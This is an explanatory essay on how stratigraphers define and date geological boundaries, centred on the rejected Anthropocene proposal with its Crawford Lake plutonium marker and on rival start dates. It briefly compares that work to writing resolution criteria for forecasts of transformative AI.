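# How expert bodies define and date turning points: the Anthropocene dispute and the dating of transformative AI

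## How geologists divide time and how a human epoch was proposed

The Anthropocene is a proposed epoch of geological time in which human activity dominates change on Earth. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and Eugene Stoermer, a lake ecologist, put the name forward in 2000. From 2009 a working group tried to add it formally to the geological time scale, with a start date and a physical reference point. In March 2024 the geologists whose approval it needed voted the proposal down, so the present is still officially part of the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago. The dispute was over what a boundary in geological time is for, where this one should go, and whether such a recent change belongs on the scale at all. Hardly anyone involved doubted that people had changed the planet profoundly.

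### Layers, ranks and boundaries

Sediment settles in layers, and in an undisturbed pile the upper layers are younger than the ones beneath. This rule, called superposition, gives the order of events at one cliff or in one core, but it cannot match the layers of a cliff in Wales with those of a cliff in China. Geologists do this matching, which they call correlation, by looking for signals of the same age in both places, such as fossils, chemical changes, reversals of the Earth's magnetic field, and minerals that can be dated by their radioactive decay.

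Rock type alone is a poor guide to age, because the same kind of environment can produce the same rock at different times. When the sea advances inland over thousands of years, the beach moves with it and leaves a single sheet of sandstone that is older at the seaward end. Geologists call the base of such a sheet diachronous, meaning that it formed at different times in different places.

The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Stratigraphic Guide*, by contrast, defines each unit of the official time scale as all the rocks formed during a specific interval of time and no others. A unit's boundaries must therefore be synchronous, meaning the same age everywhere on Earth, though the commission adds that in practice they are synchronous only as far as the available dating methods can show. Every unit has two names, one for the interval of time and one for the rocks formed during it.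 Units of lower rank nest inside units of higher rank.

| Unit of time | Rocks of that time | The unit we live in | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon | Eonothem | Phanerozoic | about 539 million years ago |
| Era | Erathem | Cenozoic | 66 million years ago |
| Period | System | Quaternary | 2.58 million years ago |
| Epoch | Series | Holocene | 11,700 years ago |
| Age | Stage | Meghalayan | 4,200 years ago |

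Epochs are divided into ages, so the base of an epoch is also the base of its first age. Anyone who proposes a new epoch therefore has to propose a new age as well. The old units end where the new ones begin, so a formal Anthropocene would have ended both the Holocene Epoch and the Meghalayan Age.

### The golden spike

Geologists named most of these units in the nineteenth century, from places in Europe where the rocks were easy to study, and they rarely fixed the boundaries. Finney and Edwards (2016) explain in *The “Anthropocene” epoch* that the reference areas for neighbouring units were often far apart, with strata missing at the top or bottom. As correlation improved, geologists found that units they had thought were consecutive overlapped or had gaps between them.

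The remedy, in use since 1972, is the Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point, or GSSP. It is a single point in one section of layers, sometimes marked with a metal "golden spike", that defines the base of a unit. The top of a unit is the base of the next one up, so there can be no gaps or overlaps between units. If someone later discovers a hidden break in the layers at the chosen level, the missing time belongs to the lower unit by definition.

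Geologists define a boundary by a point in the rock. They measure that point's age in years, and can revise the number without moving the boundary. (For most of the time before the Phanerozoic, they instead define boundaries by round numbers of years, though they are trying to replace these with GSSPs.) To recognise the same moment elsewhere, they use a primary marker, which is the signal in the layers chosen to identify the boundary worldwide, and secondary markers close to it.

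The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Points* sets out what a candidate section should offer:

- an observable, unambiguous change at the boundary level, such as the first appearance of a fossil species or a shift in chemistry;
- other signals near the same level, so that correlation does not hang on one marker, and markers that also turn up in sections around the world;
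- continuous deposition through the boundary, in a thick enough sequence and with no change in the kind of sediment;
- layers that earth movements and metamorphism have left alone, preferably with minerals suitable for radiometric dating;
- free access for researchers of all nationalities, and protection of the site.

The commission's guide also recommends choosing marine rocks with abundant, widespread fossils and keeping to traditional boundaries where possible. Few places could meet all these criteria. Aretz and Hesselbo, in *Global Stratotype Sections and Points (GSSP) and Stratotypes*, call every existing GSSP the best available compromise between the criteria and the actual rocks. They also give an example of why requiring several markers is useful. The primary marker for the base of the Devonian was later found below the official point, but the boundary stayed where it was because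 other signals could identify it.

Geologists often place a boundary at a level they can trace worldwide rather than at the moment when something enormous happened. Finney and Edwards point out that the bases of the Ordovician, Devonian, Carboniferous and Permian lie at the lowest occurrence of a single species of graptolite or conodont, two groups of small extinct sea animals, because those levels offered the best prospect of worldwide correlation. Even for the mass extinctions that ended the Permian and the Triassic, Aretz and Hesselbo note, the rules led geologists to place the boundary among the recovering animals that came afterwards. The boundary for the best-known catastrophe, 66 million years ago, is an exception. It lies in a reddish, iridium-rich layer in Tunisia, at the horizon where the dinosaurs disappear.

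So a spike marks the level that geologists can most reliably find again, and its position is weak evidence of how much the world changed there. Some stratigraphers are uncomfortable with this. Aretz and Hesselbo warn that a boundary is a failure if it means something only to stratigraphers. Both views reappeared in the argument over the Anthropocene.

### A success: the base of the Holocene

The method has worked for a young unit, the Holocene. Geologists long placed its start by convention at 10,000 radiocarbon years before the present, a figure that the scientists who adopted it regarded as temporary. In 2008 the International Union of Geological Sciences replaced that convention by ratifying a GSSP at a depth of 1,492.45 metres in an ice core from central Greenland.

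Snow there builds up in yearly layers and turns to ice, which preserves a chemical record of the climate. Walker, Johnsen and colleagues (2009), in *Formal definition and dating of the GSSP (Global Stratotype Section and Point)*, put the boundary at the first signs of warming after the Younger Dryas, the last cold phase of the Pleistocene. The primary marker is a jump in deuterium excess, a quantity calculated from the heavy hydrogen and heavy oxygen in the ice that reflects conditions where the water evaporated. According to the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *GSSP for Holocene Stage*, that jump took about three years. The other changes were slower. Annual precipitation doubled within a decade or two, the oxygen isotopes took several decades to reach their new values, and dust fell to a tenth of its former level.

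Walker and colleagues counted annual layers in the ice and dated the boundary to 11,700 years before AD 2000, with a maximum counting error of 99 years. (The commission's page gives 69.) Geologists can therefore locate the boundary to the nearest centimetre, but their date for it could be off by up to a century. The GSSP system allows this uncertainty because the boundary is defined by its position in the ice.

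This section in Greenland ice lacks the usual preferred features, a marine setting and abundant fossils, but its record is exceptionally clear and finely resolved. To link it to records elsewhere in the world, the geologists added five auxiliary sections: lake sediments in Germany, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, and sea-floor sediments from the Cariaco Basin off Venezuela. Ten years later they divided the Holocene into three ages, using two points in Greenland ice and one in a mineral deposit from a cave in Meghalaya, in north-east India. So geologists did not automatically rule out a GSSP because it was extremely young or in an unusual material.

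### Who approves a boundary

A proposal passes through four bodies. For the Anthropocene these were, from the bottom up:

1. The Anthropocene Working Group (AWG), which studied the evidence and drafted the proposal.
2. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy (SQS), which looks after the most recent 2.58 million years. A subcommission has about twenty voting members, who may serve for at most twelve years.
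3. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), which keeps the official chart. Its voters are its three executive officers and the chairs of its seventeen subcommissions.
4. The executive committee of the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), which ratifies the result.

The first three need a supermajority of 60%, and the last decides by simple majority. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Statutes* (2017) calculate the 60% from the votes delivered and require at least 60% of the members to take part, whereas the commission's page on GSSPs gives the threshold as more than 60% of the voting membership. Members have thirty days to vote yes, no or abstain. Discussion must end before the ballots go out. After that, nobody may circulate arguments to the voters, and a member who does so forfeits the vote.

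Working groups are meant to be temporary. Each gets four years, with one four-year extension, and must dissolve and reconvene if it needs longer. A working group's vote binds only the group itself. Its members have chosen to spend years on one boundary, while the subcommission above it is responsible for a whole stretch of the time scale, so the two can disagree about the same proposal. If the subcommission rejects it, the proposal goes no further.

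No one may propose changing a boundary for ten years after it is ratified. This spares people who have used it to label maps, cores and museum drawers from soon having to relabel them.

### From a newsletter to a vote

Crutzen grew irritated at a scientific meeting as speaker after speaker described rapid global change in "the Holocene". According to the Geological Society, he interrupted to say that we were no longer in the Holocene, paused, and then said we were in "the Anthropocene". He then found that Stoermer had already coined the word and used it among colleagues, and he invited Stoermer to publish it with him.

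Crutzen and Stoermer (2000) published *The Anthropocene* as a two-page article in a research programme's newsletter. They listed what people had done to the planet: population had grown tenfold in three centuries, human action had transformed 30 to 50% of the land surface, coal and oil burning released at least twice as much sulphur dioxide as all natural sources, and carbon dioxide in the air had risen by more than 30%. They wrote that any specific start date seemed "somewhat arbitrary", but suggested the latter part of the eighteenth century, when ice cores show greenhouse gases starting to climb and James Watt was improving the steam engine. They expected other proposals, and thought some people might want to include the whole Holocene.

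Crutzen and Stoermer were making a case about the state of the planet, and they nominated no layer as the boundary. Finney, who chaired the ICS when he and Edwards wrote their article, treated this as a basic defect, because every other unit on the chart began with strata that somebody wanted to classify, while the Anthropocene began with an idea. His objection slightly overstates the contrast, since Crutzen and Stoermer did cite ice cores and lake sediments. But the search for a boundary in the layers did come later, and it was meant to fit a concept that already existed.

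In 2008, a group of British geologists published a paper asking whether the new epoch was real and how it might be defined. The SQS set up the AWG the next year to answer these questions. The AWG's members included earth scientists, historians and a specialist in international law, and it held its binding votes ten years later.

The results, on the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the ‘Anthropocene’* page, came out in May 2019. Members voted on whether to treat the Anthropocene as a formal unit with a GSSP, and whether its primary marker should be one of the signals from around the middle of the twentieth century. Of 34 eligible members, 33 voted, and both proposals passed 29 to 4. The group had now settled on a formal epoch and dropped the idea of an eighteenth-century start.

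In July 2023 the AWG announced that it had chosen Crawford Lake in Ontario as its site, where sediment forms a countable layer each year. The proposal put the base of an Anthropocene Epoch, and of a Crawfordian Age within it, at the level for 1952, where plutonium from nuclear weapons tests rises sharply. Three auxiliary sections, in Japan, China and Poland, supported it.

The SQS rejected the proposal, and the result was made public on 5 March 2024. IBB-CSIC (2024), the botanical institute in Barcelona, reports 12 votes against, 4 in favour and 2 abstentions. Some of those involved disputed the conduct of the vote, but the International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) approved the outcome on 20 March. Of the seventeen subcommission chairs, fifteen had backed the outcome, one abstained and one declared a conflict of interest. The union also thanked the AWG for its data on human impacts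 and said it expected the concept of the Anthropocene to remain widely used.

Many people who forecast artificial intelligence face a similar task when they try to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Before such a date can be right or wrong, someone has to say what counts as arrival, what observation would show it, and who decides. Forecasters put their answers into resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether and when a forecast has come true. Legislators and AI companies face the same choices when they write a trigger, a threshold that brings a duty, restriction or right into effect once it is crossed. The geologists at least had a rulebook and a recognised chain of command, and the change they were trying to date had already left traces in sediment, whereas forecasters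 usually have to write their definition before the event.

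## What a boundary marker does: plutonium in Crawford Lake

The AWG used plutonium to mark its boundary, but its members did not think that plutonium had transformed the planet. The change that mattered to them was the worldwide surge in population, industry and trade after the Second World War. Plutonium was the marker in the layers, and the point that defined the boundary was 17.5 centimetres down a frozen core from Crawford Lake.

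### The change

Earth scientists call the post-war surge the Great Acceleration. In *Unprecedented planetary change in a human lifetime?*, Turner, the AWG's former secretary, and Waters, its chair from 2020, give some of the figures. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and has around 8 billion now. Engineers have built some 58,000 large dams since the middle of the twentieth century, about two a day, and in sixty years these cut the sediment that rivers carry to the sea by 46%. People use about twenty times more sediment than in 1950, and they now move over fifteen times as much as natural processes do. *Jan Zalasiewicz, Colin Waters and Martin Head discuss the Anthropocene* (2026) adds that plastics, aluminium and even supermarket chickens follow much the same curve.

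These curves are steep, but they bend upwards over a decade or two, earlier in some countries than in others, and none of them has an obvious first day. A geologist with a core from a lake in Patagonia could not use world population to decide which millimetre of mud begins the new epoch, so the AWG needed a marker in the mud itself.

### Why plutonium

Open-air nuclear tests threw plutonium into the atmosphere, and winds carried it around the world. The amounts rose sharply after thermonuclear explosions began in late 1952. McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues (2025) explain in *High-resolution analysis of the varved succession at Crawford lake* that the AWG chose plutonium because scientists know how much the tests released and when, and because the fallout came down across the globe at practically the same time. Plutonium is also close to the detection limit in Crawford Lake mud from the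 1930s, so its later rise is easy to see. An AWG statement hosted by the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy calls the bomb-test radionuclides the "sharpest and most globally synchronous" of the mid-century signals.

Plutonium also lasts for thousands of years. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in 24,110 years, so if someone had scattered it at the start of the Holocene, about 70% would still be there today. Caesium-137, another product of the tests, has a half-life of only about thirty years, and hardly any will remain three centuries from now. But plutonium is still short-lived compared with the older epochs. After a quarter of a million years, less than a thousandth of the plutonium-239 will be left, and geologists of that time would have to rely on other signals.

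Plutonium marks the shift in the Earth system but did not cause it. McCarthy, who led the team that studied Crawford Lake, and her co-authors write that the shift "is not attributed to nuclear fallout" but to the overwhelming effects of people during the Great Acceleration. They also compare the first hydrogen bomb to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, since each supplies a nominal moment for the start of a unit. The comparison applies only to timing. The asteroid left the iridium and, on the usual account, also killed the dinosaurs, while the hydrogen bomb left plutonium but did not cause changes such as dam building.

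### Twelve sites and three rounds of voting

The AWG looked for places where it could count layers year by year. According to Turner and Waters, no earlier GSSP had allowed geologists to name a precise year, but the group wanted to name one here, where geological time overlapped with the calendar. The Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, found money for the laboratory work.

According to an August 2023 article in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the AWG asked competing teams to submit papers on their sites to a journal, *The Anthropocene Review*. Twelve teams met the deadline of 1 July 2022, and nine of the sites passed peer review. The twelve teams studied lake mud from Canada and China, a Californian reservoir, mud from San Francisco Bay, seabed from Japan and the Baltic, two coral reefs, a Polish peat bog, Antarctic ice, an Italian stalagmite,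 and the soil and rubble under a square in Vienna. The deposits above the proposed boundary ranged in thickness from 4 millimetres, in the stalagmite, to 34.9 metres.

San Francisco Bay, the stalagmite and the Viennese square dropped out at peer review and became reference sections. Construction and wartime destruction had left gaps in the Viennese layers. In the cave, rainwater seeped through soil and bedrock before reaching the stalagmite, so the signals arrived weakened and a decade or two late. A boundary placed there would have had the wrong date even if every measurement were correct.

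The voting figures come from the newsletter of the Anthropocene Working Group (2024). All 23 voting members took part in each round, and a site needed 60% of the vote.

| Site | December 2022 | February 2023 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford Lake, Canada | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Sihailongwan Lake, China | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Beppu Bay, Japan | 4 | 3 | – |
| Searsville Lake, United States | 3 | – | – |
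| Abstentions | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Crawford Lake received 14 of 23 votes, or 60.9%, and would have failed with one fewer. The close result is only weak evidence against the lake, because Turner and Waters thought many of the sites could have served, and the rise in bomb fallout has practically the same date at both finalists, 1952 to 1953.

### How the lake keeps a calendar

Crawford Lake fills a limestone sinkhole. It covers only 2.4 hectares but is 24 metres deep, and the water below 15.5 metres never mixes with the water above. *The varved succession of Crawford Lake, Milton, Ontario, Canada* (McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues, 2023) describes how layers form on the lake bed. In summer, once the surface water is warmer than 15 °C and alkaline enough, calcite crystals grow in it and sink, leaving a thin pale layer. In autumn, the upper water turns over and dark organic matter settles on top.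 Each pair of layers records one year and is about 1.4 millimetres thick in twentieth-century sediment.

In most lakes, worms and other animals would churn this up, but the bottom water here is slightly salty, and nothing larger than microscopic crustaceans lives in it. The water also contains oxygen, which is highly unusual for a lake whose waters do not mix. The team thinks the oxygen helps stop plutonium from moving through the mud after it has settled.

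To collect the layers intact, researchers lower a very cold metal tube into the lake bed, leave it there for about half an hour while mud freezes to the outside, and then pull it up.

### Which year?

The AWG had not yet settled the year when it chose the lake. The proposal it voted on put the boundary at 1950, but the plutonium measurements were not precise enough to identify a single year. The laboratory's method needed at least 0.6 grams of dry sediment per sample, more than one year's layer could provide, so the team pooled two to six years of sediment in each sample. Plutonium rose from a background of about 0.0004 becquerels per gram to 0.0048 in a sample that covered 1950 to 1953, so the increase lay somewhere within those four years. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The team picked 1950 mainly because radiocarbon laboratories count years "before present" from that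 date, and because many Earth system scientists were already using it.

On 12 and 13 April 2023 the team went back and took eight new cores from a raft. In a cold room they separated individual years with a scalpel, following the curve of each layer. A laboratory in Vienna then measured the plutonium by accelerator mass spectrometry, which counts atoms directly and can work with much smaller samples.

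The new cores first revealed a dating error. Caesium and plutonium both peaked in the layer labelled 1962, although fallout worldwide peaked in 1963. The team had been counting from an unusually thick pale layer, which it had assigned to 1935, believing it to be the hottest and driest year of the Dust Bowl. Toronto weather records pointed to 1936 instead. That summer was warmer, with 212 millimetres of rain from June to September, compared with 271 the year before. McCarthy and colleagues therefore moved the thick layer to 1936 and added a year to everything above it. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the known history of fallout prompted the recount that then dated the fallout, but the weather records provide independent support for the correction.

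With the corrected dates, the measurements run as follows. The last column gives the number of plutonium-240 atoms for each atom of plutonium-239.

| Year of layer | Plutonium (becquerels per gram) | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.0006 | 0.122 |
| 1950 | 0.0011 | 0.081 |
| 1951 | 0.0005 | 0.071 |
| 1952 | 0.0036 | 0.069 |
| 1953 | 0.0059 | 0.078 |
| 1954 | 0.0088 | 0.098 |
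| 1960 | 0.0104 | 0.158 |
| 1963 | 0.0299 | 0.161 |

Plutonium activity rises about sevenfold between 1951 and 1952, but it remains tiny, with a gram of the 1952 layer producing one plutonium decay about every five minutes. The activity dips in 1960, during a pause in nuclear testing, and peaks in 1963, the year of the treaty that ended most open-air tests.

Crawford Lake's layers from the late 1940s already contain a little plutonium, and the 1950 layer has twice as much as the one above it. The AWG had chosen the first *major* rise as its marker, so it had to define "major". The ballot paper dated the rise to the midpoint between the two neighbouring years with the largest proportional increase, within a run of samples that all contain detectable plutonium. That gives the autumn of 1952.

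In October 2023 the members voted again, and 18 preferred 1952 while 4 preferred 1950. The ballot described 1950 as a convenient date that fitted the common understanding of when the Great Acceleration began. 1950 was arguably as close to the change as 1952, but it lost because it did not match the marker.

The point then had to move as well, because measurements had used up all the material in the core where the Anthropocene Working Group had placed it, at 16.2 centimetres in CRA23-BC-1F-A, and researchers must be able to re-examine a reference point. With one abstention and no votes against, the members switched to a sister core, CRA23-BC-1F-B, in which the boundary between the pale summer layer and the dark autumn layer of 1952 lies at 17.5 centimetres (Turner and Waters give 17.0). They also agreed, by 19 votes out of 22, on a notional starting time of 07:15 on 1 November 1952 in the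 Marshall Islands (the afternoon of 31 October in Ontario), when the United States detonated Ivy Mike, the first hydrogen bomb.

Over about a year, the proposed point moved from one core to a second and then a third, and its date shifted by two years, while the team relabelled the layers by one year. The AWG's account of the Great Acceleration stayed the same.

The plutonium ratios in the last column of the table fit poorly with the choice of Ivy Mike. Hydrogen bombs tested in the Pacific produced plutonium with a ratio above 0.21, and the average for global fallout is about 0.18. The 1952 layer has the lowest ratio in the series, 0.069. McCarthy and colleagues link such low values to small fission bombs like those that the United States tested in Nevada, upwind of the lake. Much of the plutonium at the proposed golden spike therefore probably came from Nevada, and not from the explosion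 whose time was to mark the official start of the epoch. This matters little for correlation, because plutonium rises at almost the same date in the Chinese lake. But even this marker varies by region, so evidence from a single lake is not enough.

### Secondary markers and auxiliary sites

A boundary has one primary marker because the rules require one, but *Part 1* of the AWG's formal submission (Waters, Turner and colleagues, 2024) lists many others, including microplastics, soot, pesticides and other contaminants, shifts in carbon and nitrogen isotopes, and the remains of species that people have carried to new continents. Philip Gibbard, a Quaternary geologist at Cambridge and a voting member of the SQS, therefore described the proposal too harshly when he told Eos in April 2024 that other epochs rest on a whole series of elements, while this one had a single set of radionuclide markers.

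In Crawford Lake itself, the secondary markers around the 1952 level include:

- **Radiocarbon.** The tests also created carbon-14, and most of the later layers contain an excess of it, even though old carbon dissolved from the limestone partly masks the signal.
- **Fly ash.** These are tiny balls of carbon that form when coal and oil burn at high temperature. In the early 1950s they reach more than 18,000 per gram of dry sediment, twelve times the average for the early part of the century.
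- **Nitrogen isotopes.** The share of heavy nitrogen falls as people burn more fuel and make more fertiliser. It was already falling by 1912, soon after the invention of artificial fertiliser and the opening of steelworks nearby.
- **Metals and living things.** Copper, lead and zinc increase, elm pollen drops because of Dutch elm disease, and acid rain makes the summer calcite layers thinner.

Most of these are more directly tied to the Great Acceleration than plutonium is, because they come from the burning, farming and shipping that made it up. They are also more local. During the post-war boom, mills in nearby Hamilton made half of Canada's steel, and much of the lake's fly ash came from there. When the AWG announced its choice, an expert commenting for Science Media Centre España said that lakes in general respond to nearby fires, waterworks and shifts in vegetation as well as to global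 changes, so geologists need other sections to tell the signals apart.

The ICS had just begun to require such auxiliary sections. In August 2023 the AWG's members voted on five candidates and could support more than one. Beppu Bay received 20 of the 21 votes, Sihailongwan Lake 19 and the Śnieżka peat bog in Poland 16, and these three went into the proposal. Beppu Bay has marine mud, in which researchers measured nearly a hundred indicators, many of which begin or change markedly in the early 1950s. The Polish bog gets all its water and nutrients from rain, so the material it collects comes from the air, not from rivers or local runoff. Sihailongwan Lake has yearly layers like Crawford Lake's but is on another continent. A geologist who found the plutonium rise at all four sites, with fly ash climbing at about the same level, would have little reason to attribute the Crawford Lake record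 to pollution from Hamilton.

The compiled evidence appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Nature Reviews Earth & Environment*, in September 2026, two and a half years after the vote. Zalasiewicz and colleagues count over a hundred lines of evidence from the 12 locations. Eco News' *Global evidence reveals the scale of humanity's imprint in Earth's geology* (2026) quotes one of the 29 scientists involved, Andrea Borsato, who studied the Italian stalagmite, on seeing the same signal "almost simultaneously in very different environments". Borsato also acknowledges that some of the standard markers were too faint to detect in the cave. Peer review gives the evidence some added weight, but the review covers the same sites as the 2023 proposal and comes largely from the people who wrote that proposal, so it documents their case better without independently testing it. Few people disputed the physical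 evidence, and by the proposers' own account the disagreement was over whether seven decades can make an epoch.

### Would another marker have done?

Fernanda Quaglio, a palaeontologist in São Paulo, told Eos that the marker was not the issue and that plastics could have served. She is right that the idea of the Anthropocene does not require plutonium, but plastics would have made a worse marker. They came into mass use gradually, from the 1950s onwards, and reached a given lake or seabed whenever people nearby began throwing them away. The lowest plastic in the mud would therefore be older near a big city than on a remote coast. Geologists have the same problem with the base of a beach sandstone.

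Fly ash is a stronger candidate. Only industrial burning makes it, it turns up even in Antarctic ice, and it comes directly from the fuel that powered the Great Acceleration. But it first appears in the nineteenth century and then increases faster in the twentieth, so a boundary based on it would need a rule for how much acceleration is enough, and the answer would vary with the distance to the nearest power station. Fly ash is a proxy for the burning of fossil fuels, meaning something easier to measure that stands in for it. Plutonium is a poor proxy for industry, and its use is to mark a date.

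Suppose the superpowers had tested their bombs but the postwar economic boom had never come. Plutonium would still rise in the 1952 layer, just as sharply and widely, and Crawford Lake would still look like a good place for a golden spike. But the levels of fly ash, nitrogen and metals above that layer would be much like those below it. Geologists would use the plutonium for dating, as they use volcanic ash, and nobody would propose a new epoch.

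Without nuclear bombs, the boom would still have brought the dams, the fertiliser and the carbon dioxide, and the argument for a new epoch would be about as strong as it is now. The AWG would have had no plutonium or radiocarbon spike to use as a marker, and would probably have fallen back on fly ash. Its boundary would then have been uncertain by some years, perhaps by a decade or two, from one region to the next, and it would have had to give up its exact year and minute. For most purposes this uncertainty would hardly matter, since the accepted date for the start of the Holocene may be off by up to a century.

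The two histories were not wholly independent, because building a hydrogen bomb took a large industrial economy. But they did not have to coincide so closely. If the first hydrogen bombs had exploded in 1965, the AWG would have had to choose between a sharp marker thirteen years too late and a blurred one at the right time.

José Luis Granados Mateo, a philosopher of science, and Jaume Navarro examine the failed proposal in a 2026 article in *Perspectives on Science* and argue that it exposed two gaps. Granados Mateo introduces the problem in Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026) with the question "An excellent marker, but for what?" The vote rejected one attempt to turn the evidence of rapid planetary change into an official division of time, according to Mapping Ignorance, but it did not change the sediments or that evidence.

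A stratigrapher could answer that markers do not normally cause the changes they mark. The conodonts and graptolites at the base of several older periods did not. This is a fair defence of plutonium as a marker, but even an excellent marker is not evidence that geologists have chosen the right change to mark. Plutonium lets a geologist anywhere in the world find the layer that formed in the early 1950s. Choosing that layer over one from the age of steam or the first farms requires separate reasons.

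## Rival start dates and the criteria behind them

Researchers have proposed start dates for the Anthropocene that run from before the end of the last ice age to the 1960s. They disagree about some of the evidence, but mostly about what the boundary should mark. Some want it to mark the first human influence on the whole planet. Others want it to mark an irreversible change, the main cause of today's changes, or the time when human influence became global and dominant.

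In *Defining the Anthropocene* (2015), the geographers Lewis and Maslin checked each candidate against the requirements for a GSSP. The earliest ones failed. People used fire in the early Pleistocene, but a layer of charcoal records only a local fire. About half of the world's large mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but at different times on different continents, and the losses ranged from 18% of large-mammal genera in Africa to 88% in Australia.

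Lewis and Maslin also point out that whether a change counts as synchronous depends on how precisely geologists can date it. Millions of years later, an extinction that took 40,000 years looks instantaneous. Geologists can date recent layers to the year or decade, and at that resolution almost everything people have done looks diachronous. The main exceptions are changes in gases that mix quickly through the whole atmosphere. The demand for a synchronous marker therefore favours some kinds of human influence over others, regardless of their importance.

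### First influence: early farming

Crutzen and Stoermer based their eighteenth-century date partly on the rise of greenhouse gases in ice cores. Ruddiman (2003), in *The Anthropogenic Greenhouse Era Began Thousands of Years Ago*, looked further back in the ice and dated the start of human influence on these gases to 8,000 years ago for carbon dioxide and 5,000 years ago for methane.

The methane argument starts from a natural cycle in which, for 350,000 years, methane had risen and fallen with the strength of summer sunshine, which varies over about 23,000 years as the Earth's orientation in its orbit changes. Strong summer sun heats the tropical land, the rising air draws in monsoon rain from the sea, and the rain floods wetlands, which give off methane. Methane last peaked between 11,000 and 10,500 years ago and then fell along with the sunshine. But about 5,000 years ago it began to rise,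 even though the sunshine kept weakening. By the eve of industrialisation it had risen by 100 parts per billion (ppb) to about 700. Going by earlier cycles, Ruddiman thought it should have been about 450, so he put the human contribution at 250 ppb.

He applied the same reasoning to carbon dioxide. In each of the three previous warm periods between ice ages, it peaked early and then declined for more than 10,000 years. In the present one, it fell from 268 parts per million (ppm) to 261 by 8,000 years ago, then climbed to between 280 and 285. Ruddiman expected it to fall to between 240 and 245, about 40 ppm lower. He attributed the difference to farmers clearing forests across Eurasia, and the extra methane to irrigated rice. He estimated that the two gases warmed the planet by about 0.8 °C before industry began, enough to prevent an ice sheet from forming in north-eastern Canada.

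A large part of this effect is a decline that never happened. It accounts for 150 of the 250 ppb of methane and 15 to 20 of the 40 ppm of carbon dioxide. Nobody can measure that part in the ice, and its size depends on which earlier warm periods one compares with the present. (The choice may not matter much here: according to Lewis and Maslin, the closest orbital match, almost 800,000 years ago, also suggests about 240 ppm.)

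The amount of carbon is a bigger difficulty. By Ruddiman's own scaling, a 40 ppm anomaly requires the land to have lost about 320 billion tonnes of carbon, and he argued that natural vegetation changes could explain only about a tenth of that. Early farmers would then have had to release most of the rest. For comparison, Lewis and Maslin put all human emissions since 1750 at 555 billion tonnes. *Mapping past human land use using archaeological data* notes that several models of past land cover show only minor changes worldwide before the Industrial Revolution, and correspondingly small emissions. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, also lists two natural explanations for the rise in carbon dioxide that predate Ruddiman's paper: a slow adjustment in ocean chemistry and the growth of coral reefs. For methane, one modelling study attributes the upturn to the effect of orbital changes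 on tropical wetlands.

Even if Ruddiman is right about the cause, his hypothesis gives a weak boundary. The carbon dioxide curve bends too gently to have an identifiable turning point. The methane curve has one, a minimum in Greenland ice 5,020 years before 1950, and Lewis and Maslin accept it as the earliest possible primary marker. They reject the date because the secondary markers (stone axes, crop pollen, the bones of domestic animals) appear at different times in different places.

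### When farming and herding spread

Stephens, Fuller and colleagues (2019) used ArchaeoGLOBE, a survey of archaeologists, to study how far apart those times were, and published the results in *Science* as *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use*. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 146 regions and chose ten points in time between 10,000 years ago and 1850. Archaeologists picked the regions they knew and judged how much of the land people were using for foraging, herding and two kinds of farming at each time. "Extensive" farming meant shifting plots and other non-continuous cultivation, and "intensive" farming meant continuous cultivation. A practice was "common" if it covered 1 to 20% of a region and "widespread" if it covered more. The 255 archaeologists who took part completed 711 questionnaires.

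Ten thousand years ago, foraging was common or widespread in 120 of the regions, and farming was established only in parts of south-west Asia. Foraging began to decline there between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, but in most other places it began to decline around 4,000 years ago or later. By 6,000 years ago, 42% of regions had at least some extensive farming, and intensive farming was common in 12, around the Mediterranean and in south-west Asia, South Asia and eastern China. By 2,000 years ago, intensive farming was common in 65.

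Herding had spread beyond south-west Asia by 8,000 years ago, and 4,000 years ago it was common or widespread across much of Eurasia and Africa, including many places where farming was not yet common. In the Americas it was limited to the Andes until Europeans brought their animals after 1500. Extensive farming became common in more regions than herding only about 3,000 years ago, when it was common in 75 regions and herding in 64.

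Stephens and colleagues conclude that foragers, farmers and herders had largely transformed the planet by 3,000 years ago. Their evidence is expert judgement. The organisers recruited archaeologists largely through English-speaking networks, and knowledge was thin for South-East Asia and for Central and West Africa. The threshold for calling farming "common" was also low, at 1% of a region's land. But the finding draws on more than a few famous sites, and it corrects HYDE, the most widely used reconstruction of past land use, which climate modellers rely on. The archaeologists dated the start of common intensive farming earlier than HYDE does in 69 of the 130 regions that are agricultural today, and later in 26. Their dates are generally later than those in KK10, a rival reconstruction.

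The survey therefore supports an early Anthropocene by strengthening the claim that people changed much of the land long before industry. But farming became common in some regions thousands of years later than in others, so its spread cannot supply a synchronous boundary. Starting the Anthropocene 8,000 years ago would also reduce the Holocene to only 3,700 years, and the nineteenth-century geologists who named the Holocene already thought of human presence as one of its features.

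### An irreversible exchange: 1610

Lewis and Maslin preferred a start date that nobody had proposed before. After 1492, ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava to Europe, Africa and Asia, and wheat, sugar cane, horses, cattle, pigs and rats to the Americas. Continents that had been separate for some 200 million years began to share species again. Populations and economies may recover from almost any shock, but this mixing of species cannot be reversed, and it will be visible in the fossil record. Lewis and Maslin treat this permanence as the essential feature of a new epoch.

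Species spread between continents too gradually to give a sharp line, although maize pollen appears in a European marine core from 1600. Lewis and Maslin instead chose a dip in carbon dioxide of 7 to 10 ppm, recorded in Antarctic ice, as their marker. The lowest value, 271.8 ppm, occurs at a depth of 285.2 metres in the Law Dome core, and they date it to 1610, give or take 15 years. They call the marker the Orbis spike, from the Latin for "world".

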